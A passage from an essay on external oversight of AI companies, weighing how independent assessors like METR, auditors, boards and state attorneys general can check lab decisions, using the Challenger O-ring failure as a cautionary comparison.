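Outside assessors may also share the company's assumptions. If METR and Anthropic's staff learned the same methods and trust the same tests, a second review will catch fewer mistakes than you would expect from an independent one. The risk assessors at Thiokol and NASA had plenty of expertise, but none of them compared O-ring damage with temperature across all the flights.

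But the objection leaves out how much an argument's outcome depends on where the person making it works. Ruiz and a METR researcher might interpret a result the same way, but only the researcher can publish it without the chief executive's approval. A committee's own evaluator doesn't need the product team's goodwill to be reappointed. The researcher and the evaluator can be useful without knowing more than Ruiz, because sometimes the main obstacle is that people who understand a danger are afraid to report it or can't reach anyone able to act.

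Reviewers further from the technical work can also answer narrower questions. An auditor can check whether Tarn ran the tests it promised, which is easier than deciding whether the model is safe. Directors can ask whether leadership answered the auditor's findings. Someone must still make the hard value judgement about how much risk to accept, but a board or regulator can do this knowing what the technical disagreement is.

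Outside checks can do harm too, so it matters whom they answer to. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a mistaken warning, and a regulator can delay a useful medical tool. Because Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, stockholders can't easily dismiss them for opposing a profitable launch. The public can't dismiss them either, even if they approve a dangerous launch. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose who joins them, but they answer to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom voters elect. In November, California's attorney general took the foundation to court.
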